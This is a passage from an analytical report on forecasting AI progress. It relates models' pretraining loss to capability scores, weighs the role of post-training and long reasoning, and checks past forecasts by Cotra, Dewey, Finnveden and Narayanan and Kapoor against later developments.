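The whole range is narrow, and loss declined unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, an acceleration that Cotra and Denain analysed for METR.

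These figures count against the extreme version of the sliver. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics, far too much to be noise. OpenAI also expects it to fall further, so a loss of 0.76 is probably not very close to the floor.

A milder version could still be true, in which each further drop in loss improves capabilities more than an equal drop before it. A rough check is possible with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a score of 113, GPT-4 a score of 126 and GPT-4.5 a score of 138. None of the three is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The two gains were similar, but loss fell by 0.08 in the first step and only about 0.034 in the second, so each unit of loss reduction added about twice as many points in the second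 step. But GPT-4.5 came out nearly two years after GPT-4, and better post-training in that time could explain the difference.

OpenAI also matched losses to abilities, such as groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, only after seeing what the models could do. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". The mathematics also depended on post-training and long reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning does not lower the measured perplexity.

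The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction because OpenAI published it in advance. But "transformative capabilities" could mean many things, so the prediction will be hard to check. A list of specific tasks that models should be able to do at 0.70 but not at 0.76 would be a much better test.

Mowshowitz notes that the measurements may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total error on a passage is 900 nats, its loss per token is 0.90 when the passage is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when it is split into 900, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. This effect distorts comparisons between model families unless corrected, and Taylor and McCoy propose a correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. OpenAI also used only a small amount of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve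 could be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

### Gains in ability at a constant loss

Loss predicted ability well among the open models of a few years ago. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) plotted models' average benchmark scores against how well the models compressed text, and found that a straight line fitted closely. A forecaster could have extended that line to a limiting loss and read off a score.

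The trouble is that the line moves. Jared Kaplan responded to OpenAI in December 2026 by comparing the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report the numbers:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
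| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these four models but scores well below o3, so ranking them by loss would give the wrong order. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

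The open model DeepSeek-R1 is an even cleaner example. DeepSeek built this reasoning model on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, so the pretraining loss was the same. V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates how fast ability rises when loss stays the same. Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Ivanov measured the underlying pretrained model's loss on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch index. A linear formula that predicted the score from the loss and the release date explained 90 percent of the variance in scores.

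At a fixed loss, the score on Epoch AI's scale rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent, so by this estimate about half of the progress would have happened even if pretraining loss had stopped falling. Three years at 6.9 points a year would add 21 points, which is the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

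Ivanov's choice of web text, code or a mixture made little difference. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI's series exaggerates progress by testing only on code, which recent models see more of in training. But 19 models over 18 months is a small sample, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading closed models. The formula also assumes that a year of better post-training adds the same number of points to a weak pretrained model as to a strong one.

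The effect could be larger in closed models. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, yet Epoch AI scores them at 137.6 and 158.7, a gain of 21 points in 14 months. Part of that gain is a one-time jump from reasoning, because GPT-5.5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan supports sharing loss data, but has three objections to using loss as a limit on AI development:

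- It misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can change the number without changing what a model can do, for example through the details of training or the format of the test text.
- A cap on loss would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

Ivanov gives an extreme example of the second problem. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

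These objections to a policy also apply to forecasts, and the third is especially relevant when data is fixed. Developers who run out of useful text could no longer lower the loss much by pretraining, so they would have the same incentive as developers under a cap and would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning. That would change the relation between loss and ability just as the limit began to matter. A forecaster who fitted the relation while text was plentiful would underestimate what the models can do.

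According to Kaplan, loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A forecaster can therefore say that a model at the limiting loss should be able to do at least certain things with today's post-training, but not that it could do nothing more. Even the lower bound is an extrapolation if nobody has trained a model with a loss that low.

### Stable and rising ceilings

Some abilities seem to depend on pretraining much more than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and ran about 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated how high a post-trained model could score given its pretraining compute. Because a few results were outliers, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of models should fall below, rather than one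 through the best scores.

They then checked whether the curves held over time by dividing models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitting the curve to one period and testing it on the next. If post-training had raised the ceiling, too many of the newer models would score above the old curve.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
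| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Little |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Little |
| IFEval | Following instructions exactly | 83% | Some, mostly early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Keeps rising |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on some tasks, models quickly reach a stable ceiling that depends on their size, while on others, most clearly mathematics, the ceiling rises over time. They also compared finished models with models that had only been pretrained. The pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

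For the first kind of task, a forecaster could in principle derive a limit on the score from a limit on model size. For mathematics, a curve fitted in 2024 gives the ceiling only for models trained with the post-training methods of 2024.

The stable ceilings may, however, partly result from how the tests work. Zhang and colleagues followed the procedure of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. On the four stable benchmarks, the leaderboard compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot reason first. It lets models write out their answers only on IFEval and MATH, the two benchmarks where the ceiling moved. Reasoning models score far above 42 percent on GPQA when they can work through the questions. Some of the ceilings that seem to be set by model size are therefore probably limits on how well models answer without reasoning first.

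### How many facts a parameter can hold

Factual recall is the clearest example of an ability that depends on model size. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store by training them on made-up biographies whose exact information content was known. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

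In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorization. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, partly because Morris and colleagues counted everything a model had memorized, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts.

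A birth date within a given century is one of about 36,500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 15 bits, or roughly eight parameters at 2 bits each. A model with 1 trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, enough for about 130 billion such dates.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how large a model must be to memorize a fixed body of text. At a loss of 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token, 15 trillion tokens contain about 39 trillion bits that the model can't predict from general patterns. Storing all of them would take about 11 trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 20 trillion at 2 bits. (These are this report's own calculations.) A larger model would have capacity that the text couldn't fill. Most of those bits record how people happened to phrase things, so a much smaller model could hold all the useful facts.

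A model with enough capacity to store a fact may still fail to learn it. If a fact appears in five documents and the model makes four passes over the text, it trains on the fact only 20 times, far fewer than in either experiment with biographies. Making the model larger doesn't add repetitions, but it may reduce the number needed. That would fit Henighan and colleagues' hypothesis that larger models learn more from each piece of data on the first pass.

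*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that recall at a given model size stayed flat over years when post-training improved a great deal, which also suggests that size limits recall. But this is a limit on what a model can remember without help. A model that can search the web can look up facts, so forecasters should state whether the model has access to such tools.

### Post-training and longer reasoning in a forecast

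The simplest way to handle post-training is to hold it fixed, as the forecast already does with data. The claim is then something like "an infinitely large model trained on this text, with the post-training methods of late 2026 and 10 million tokens of reasoning per problem, would score about X".

In a rough calculation with the replication's constants, increasing a model's size from 1 trillion parameters to infinity, while holding its training data at 15 trillion tokens, lowers its loss by 0.032 nats. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score in Kaplan's comparison was 10 points higher. At that rate, unlimited size would add about 11 points. But the Chinchilla formula describes web text, while OpenAI measures loss on code, where losses are about half as large. Comparing percentage reductions in loss instead of reductions in nats gives a gain of about 5 or 6 points.

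At Ivanov's rate, post-training and other improvements at a fixed loss would add as much in one to two years. The conversion relies on just two models, so it gives only a rough estimate. Still, it shows that a forecast based on model size alone can leave out more than half of the likely progress, even over a few years.

The alternative is to treat post-training and reasoning as separate axes. Reasoning is the easier of the two because it can be measured by the number of tokens a model writes while working on a problem. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. A forecaster can measure how the success rate changes with the number of tokens and fit a curve with its own limit, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with repeated attempts at maths problems.

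Extra reasoning has raised general scores modestly so far. Epoch AI lists five OpenAI models in both ordinary and Pro versions, with the Pro version using more computation on each question. The Pro version scored 0.3 points higher for GPT-5, 0.5 for o3, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The gain may be growing as models get better at using the extra computation, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. An index built from ordinary benchmarks may also not capture how much long reasoning helps on problems as hard as open questions in mathematics.

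Post-training is harder to express as a single variable. Compute used for reinforcement learning is one candidate, but few developers publish it. Ivanov used the release date, but a line that rises by 6.9 points a year never levels off. Nobody has published a reliable upper limit on how much post-training can improve a pretrained model. A forecaster who assumes that post-training improves without limit can therefore estimate a rate of progress, but not a capability limit.

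When reinforcement learning trains a model on maths problems and a program checks its answers, the problems and the checker count as new data, just as checked synthetic text does. A forecaster who holds all data fixed should therefore hold the problems and checkers fixed too. Fixing only the pretraining text allows them to grow, but then the forecast no longer describes what a model could learn from that text alone.

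## How past forecasts that made these choices turned out

Several forecasts published between 2020 and 2024 had to make these choices, and they can now be checked against later models. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated model size from the human brain, as did Daniel Dewey in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark scores. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in the essay *AI scaling myths* that developers were running short of text. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 also allow a test of a straight line drawn through its models up to early that year.

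| Forecast | Held fixed | Extrapolated | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Size of the model needed, from the brain | Budgets, chip prices and training methods | Transformative AI around the 2050s |
| Dewey, 2021 | Training methods | Budgets and chip prices | A reasonable chance of human-level models within 20 to 50 years |
| Finnveden, 2020 | Training methods | Benchmark scores, by way of loss | Near-perfect scores at 1,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute |
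| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | The supply of good text, more or less | Commercial pressure on model size | At most about a hundredfold more scaling, and smaller models |
| A line through OpenAI's losses | Nothing | Loss over time | A fall of 0.022 a year |

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It used six biological anchors (summarised by Epoch AI). One is all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Another is the computation one brain performs between birth and age 32. A third bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome. The remaining three, which got 65 percent of the weight, start from the brain's processing power and use a scaling law to find how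 much data a model of that size would need.

In round numbers, a neural network anchor works like this:

1. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra multiplied this by about ten, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain, which gives 10¹⁶.
2. The most expensive networks of 2020 had a certain ratio of computation to parameters. The same ratio gives a model with around 300 trillion parameters.
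3. A scaling law in which the data needed grows as N^0.8 gives about 10¹⁵ data points.
4. Each data point costs 10¹⁶ operations times the "effective horizon length", which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, or three to four words of text. Training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ operations with a horizon of one subjective second, and 3 × 10³⁸ with a horizon of a year, which is about 3 × 10⁷ subjective seconds. Cotra's median estimates covered almost exactly this range, from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸.

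Here the brain fixes the size of the model and the size determines the data, so nothing in the calculation depends on how much text exists. A million billion data points of three or four words each come to roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ tokens, over 15 times Epoch AI's estimate of the usable public stock. (This and the other conversions in this section are fresh calculations.)

Two years later, the Chinchilla study showed that data should grow roughly in proportion to model size N, not as N^0.8. This made little difference to Cotra's forecast. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 300 trillion parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 1.1 × 10³¹ operations, which matches the short-horizon anchor's estimate. The forecast's exponent was too low, but its constant was high enough to compensate at this size.

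Better training methods made more difference. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that it halves every eight months. From 2020 to 2026, training would become four to eight times more efficient at Cotra's rate and about 500 times more efficient at Ho and colleagues' rate.

If compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations in 2020 and methods improve at Cotra's rate, developers reach the equivalent of 10³¹ operations around 2030. At the faster rate of improvement, they reach it around 2027. For 10³⁸ operations, the dates are about 2040 and 2034. Faster improvement in methods brings the dates forward by only about three to six years. The rest of the gap to the 2050s comes from Cotra's expectation that compute would grow much more slowly than fourfold a year in the long run, since no company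 can spend more than the economy produces. That expectation could still turn out to be right.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the Bio Anchors report with predicting the AI boom and finds that its assumptions mostly held up better than its critics' did. But it no longer considers the report's forecast of a date around the 2050s plausible, and puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Nobody can show in 2026 that the forecast was wrong, because the 2050s haven't happened yet, but evidence since its publication can test its inputs.

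The lifetime anchor comes to about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations before adjustments. Meta used around 36 times that to train Llama 3.1 in 2024, if the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the result was not transformative. This anchor was therefore too low if taken literally, though Cotra gave it little weight. The long-horizon anchor now looks too high. It was based on the assumption that a model might need a year's worth of experience for each example it learns from. The models that solved open problems in mathematics in 2026 got most of their training from predicting tokens, where feedback arrives with every token, and then learned to reason at length in post-training. They could work on a task for millions of tokens without having needed 10³⁸ operations to learn how.

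### Dewey's upper bounds

Dewey built on Cotra's work but used the brain as an upper bound. Dewey asked how large a model would have to be to match anything a brain can do in one second. Estimates of the brain's computation in that time run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations. At about ten operations per parameter, that means 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters.

Dewey then made the model slightly larger, because a developer who spends compute efficiently stops training a model before it has learned all it can. Under the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, the efficient model must be larger than the fully trained one by a factor of

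(1 + α_N/α_D)^(α_D/α_N)

where α_N and α_D are the exponents for size and data. For the tasks Dewey considered, the factor lies between 2 and 2.25, so the bound became 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters.

The same laws give the data. For an efficiently trained model,

D = D_c × (α_D/α_N) × (N/N_c)^(α_N/α_D)

where N_c and D_c are fitted constants. Dewey's result ran from 10¹² to 10²⁶ data points. At most four of those fourteen orders of magnitude come from not knowing how much the brain computes. The others come from differences between tasks, since a model learns much faster from predicting text than from a game in which it finds out only at the end whether it won.

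DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens fall inside this range, but it is so wide that almost any figure would. The problem with the exponent is clearer at a single model size. For 200 trillion parameters, in the middle of Dewey's range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives 57 trillion tokens with the constants that Kaplan and colleagues published for text. Developers could collect that many. Chinchilla's ratio gives 4,000 trillion, 70 times as many and far more than the public stock. A forecaster using the 2020 exponents could therefore conclude that a brain-sized model had no data problem, even though the later law implies a severe one.

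Dewey checked the law against GPT-3. For that model's compute, the law predicted 127 billion parameters, reasonably close to the actual 175 billion. But OpenAI had used the same scaling laws to choose GPT-3's size, as Dewey acknowledged, so the match does not show that the laws were right. Chinchilla's ratio gives 51 billion parameters for the same compute. In 2022, Dewey added a note that the analysis did not take Chinchilla into account.

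The larger assumption was that training methods would not improve significantly for 20 to 50 years. Dewey made it knowingly, to keep the estimates conservative, and wrote that real advances could greatly reduce the compute and data required, which they later did. If methods kept doubling in efficiency every eight months, the compute needed would fall about a billionfold in twenty years, while Dewey's range for future training runs, 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ operations, spans a factor of a million. That pace is unlikely to last twenty years, but even five years of it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 180.

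Some of Dewey's less prominent remarks have held up well, including that simulation and self-play could supply training data and that people could label only a tiny fraction of the data such large runs would need. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check is consistent with both. Dewey's main conclusion, that foreseeable training runs had a reasonable chance of matching people on all but the tasks that are hardest to train, looks much more likely to be right now than it did in 2021.

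### Finnveden's benchmark scores

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) relied more directly on measurements. OpenAI had trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each and tested them on a range of benchmarks. Because the amount of data was the same for all eight, the scores showed the effect of size. Finnveden related the scores to loss, used the 2020 scaling laws to predict the loss of larger models, and estimated their scores from the predicted loss.

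Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and that developers who simply kept scaling would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough.

GPT-4 scored close to human level on some benchmarks. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, around 70 times GPT-3's. On HellaSwag, OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4, compared with 79.3 percent for GPT-3 and about 95.6 percent for people. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 51.5 to 96.3 percent. The score rose less on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, from 77.7 to 87.5 percent, while people score about 94 percent. Some of these questions may have appeared in GPT-4's training text,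 so memorization could explain part of the gains.

The outdated split between size and data explains much of the gap. With the replication's constants, GPT-3's loss was 0.191 nats above the irreducible loss. Seventy times the compute would reduce that to 0.107 with the split Kaplan and colleagues advised, or to 0.082 with Chinchilla's. Reaching 0.082 with the Kaplan split would take nearly 600 times GPT-3's compute, which is not far from Finnveden's minimum of a thousand. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided GPT-4's compute, but it suggests that predicting scores from loss was more reliable than predicting loss from compute.

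Finnveden also correctly doubted that models with near-perfect benchmark scores would be able to automate most economic activity. That limitation is easy to overlook when a forecast's vertical axis shows only a benchmark score.

### The data ceiling of 2024

In a June 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued instead that the trend was close to its end. They wrote that companies were already using all the readily available sources of data, and that developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left or might already be done. They also expected the market to favour small models, because cost, not capability, was holding back most applications.

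For about a year and a half this looked like a good forecast. Prices and speeds suggest that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that training compute would keep rising while models shrank, and that developers would focus on improving the quality of their text when they could not get more of it.

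Then pretraining picked up again. Raschka had maintained throughout 2025 that it had never plateaued and only seemed to have because reinforcement learning was more exciting. Disclosed training sets grew from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 to 33 trillion for DeepSeek, and by most outside estimates the leading models of 2026 are larger than GPT-4.

The forecast went wrong partly because of which data it counted. The essay estimates that transcribing all of YouTube, about 150 billion minutes of video, would yield well under 15 trillion tokens, because so much of it has no usable speech. But at the 22 tokens per second that Epoch AI assumed for a model that also learns from the images, the same videos (9 trillion seconds) come to about 200 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many. It is still unclear how much those tokens would help a model predict text.

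Narayanan and Kapoor were also too pessimistic about synthetic text. They thought developers were using it only to fill gaps in areas such as mathematics and code, and did not think developers could use it to increase the total volume of training data. By 2026 developers were mixing large quantities of rewritten documents into pretraining, and controlled experiments had shown that when text is scarce, training on rewritten versions works better than repeating the originals. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the successes of self-play would not carry over to every domain. They named code as a domain where it might work, and mathematics has turned out to be another.

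The forecasters' scepticism about novelty has held up worst. They leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond what their training text contains, which would mean that more text eventually stops helping, but they called the evidence incomplete. Models have solved problems that no mathematician had solved, which is strong evidence against this view.

On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known claim, that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", remains untested, because developers also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which produced much of the capability. Their broader point, that a trend line contains no sign that it is about to bend, also stands. They had in mind the speeds of processors in the 2000s and airliners in the 1970s, which stopped rising because companies decided that going faster wasn't worth it. The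 pretraining trend, however, next bent upward.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's losses fell slowly for about three years and then quickly. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, and they meet in February 2026. Over the nine months to November, the first line predicts a fall of 0.017 and the second a fall of 0.117.

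The exact ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown instead. If compute grows fourfold every year and the developer always splits it well between model size and data, the replication's exponents imply that the reducible loss falls by about 22 percent a year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall seven times as fast on the same curve, compute would have to double at least seven times as often. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, and fourteen doublings would be a 16,000-fold increase in one year, which is impossible.

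So either OpenAI's models were not on a steady course before 2026 or something else changed.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes the case that they were not. In this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed whatever was wrong, and then applied two years of accumulated research to a stock of computing power it had not been using for pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is right at the break. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave enough time for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

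The arithmetic fits this explanation. Fourfold annual growth in compute, combined with methods that double in efficiency every eight months, gives three and a half doublings of effective compute a year. A seventh of that is half a doubling, or about 1.4-fold growth. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had been growing only that fast before 2026, a return to the normal rate would be enough to produce the break. The change also looks less dramatic over a longer period. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the summer of 2026, when it was about 0.76 and the first major mathematical results came out.

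Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's models' losses also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's losses had kept falling earlier, while OpenAI's were nearly flat. We would expect this if OpenAI's slow period was the unusual one. The two companies tested on different text, so the sizes of the falls can't be compared directly.

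The rival explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which produces more capable models. Davidson thinks this extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments, though one could still occur. The evidence comes from an earlier METR report and concerns general capability, not OpenAI's loss. Even if the doubling applied in full to OpenAI's pretraining, it would explain only a small part of a sevenfold change.

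nostalgebraist is sceptical of the loop for another reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that has continued into 2026, the argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speed-up in capability, of roughly a factor of two. OpenAI's came in mid-to-late 2024, when coding agents were too weak for anyone to give them the credit, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. If AI assistance explained the later one, nostalgebraist asks, why did it look so much like the earlier one? Large-scale reinforcement learning reaching the two companies at different times would explain both. This too is about benchmark scores, so it weakens the general case for the loop without saying much about why OpenAI's loss fell.

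Pachocki expects AI-assisted research to contribute more in future than he says it has so far. His post raises the possibility of an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and Lorica reads this as including discoveries by AI itself. Whether the fall slows could help tell the explanations apart. If gw is right, it should slow once OpenAI has worked through the backlog. If AI research is the cause, it should continue at the new rate or get steeper.

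The break could also come partly from the measurements. Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI's test set is small. The tokenizer changed with GPT-4o in 2024, so it doesn't easily explain a break in 2026, but it could have exaggerated the contrast. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, losses that aren't corrected for this would make GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were, and the line before 2026 would look too flat. The choice of text matters too. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. If OpenAI has already raised the share of code, its loss on code would have fallen by more than its models improved in general.

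None of these effects seems large enough to create a sevenfold break by itself, and a real backlog of scaling fits the public facts best. But Anthropic's curve also steepened, so a cause that the companies share remains possible.

### The capability indexes that did not bend

If loss measures something like intelligence, benchmark scores should have accelerated in early 2026 as well. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break then.

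In a note of December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indexes let models use many tokens, so a company can raise its score by improving either ability. The researchers think OpenAI relied on gains from extra tokens while its loss was flat, and on better text prediction once its loss began to fall. Total progress would then look smooth even though each part was uneven. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews notes like this one less thoroughly than its research reports.

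An older comparison by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Three of its four measures of capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived, while the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, kept rising in a straight line. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so long reasoning and tool use could improve scores less.

This is the clearest case of progress from a source that a forecast leaves out. Someone who extended OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 and converted it to capability would have predicted almost no progress during the years when reasoning models arrived. Someone who then expected the 2026 fall in loss to bring an equally sharp jump in the indexes would have overestimated progress.

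### Recognising the kind of error

These mistakes leave different traces in the data, and a forecaster can look for them before the final outcome is known.

A wrong exponent causes little error near the models used in the fit, but the error grows with every order of magnitude beyond them. Kaplan and colleagues' split looked fine at GPT-3's scale, but at Dewey's scale it gave only a seventieth of the necessary text. To catch the mistake, researchers have to train a model well off the recommended path, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, because checking against models built to follow the law, as GPT-3 was, can't reveal it.

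When an input that a forecast held fixed changes, the old curve can still describe the old conditions accurately. GPT-3's eight models showed Finnveden the effect of size on models trained on 300 billion tokens, but GPT-4 was trained under different conditions. A sign of such a change is a revision of the input itself, such as a new estimate of usable text that rises severalfold in two years while the web barely grows.

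When a forecast leaves out a variable that is improving, newer models do better than older ones at the same value of the quantity being extrapolated. o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same loss but very different scores, and Ivanov found the same pattern among open models. Adding a date to the formula can account for this drift for a few years, but it doesn't predict where the drift will end. A limit calculated without the missing variable therefore applies only to the methods in use at the time.
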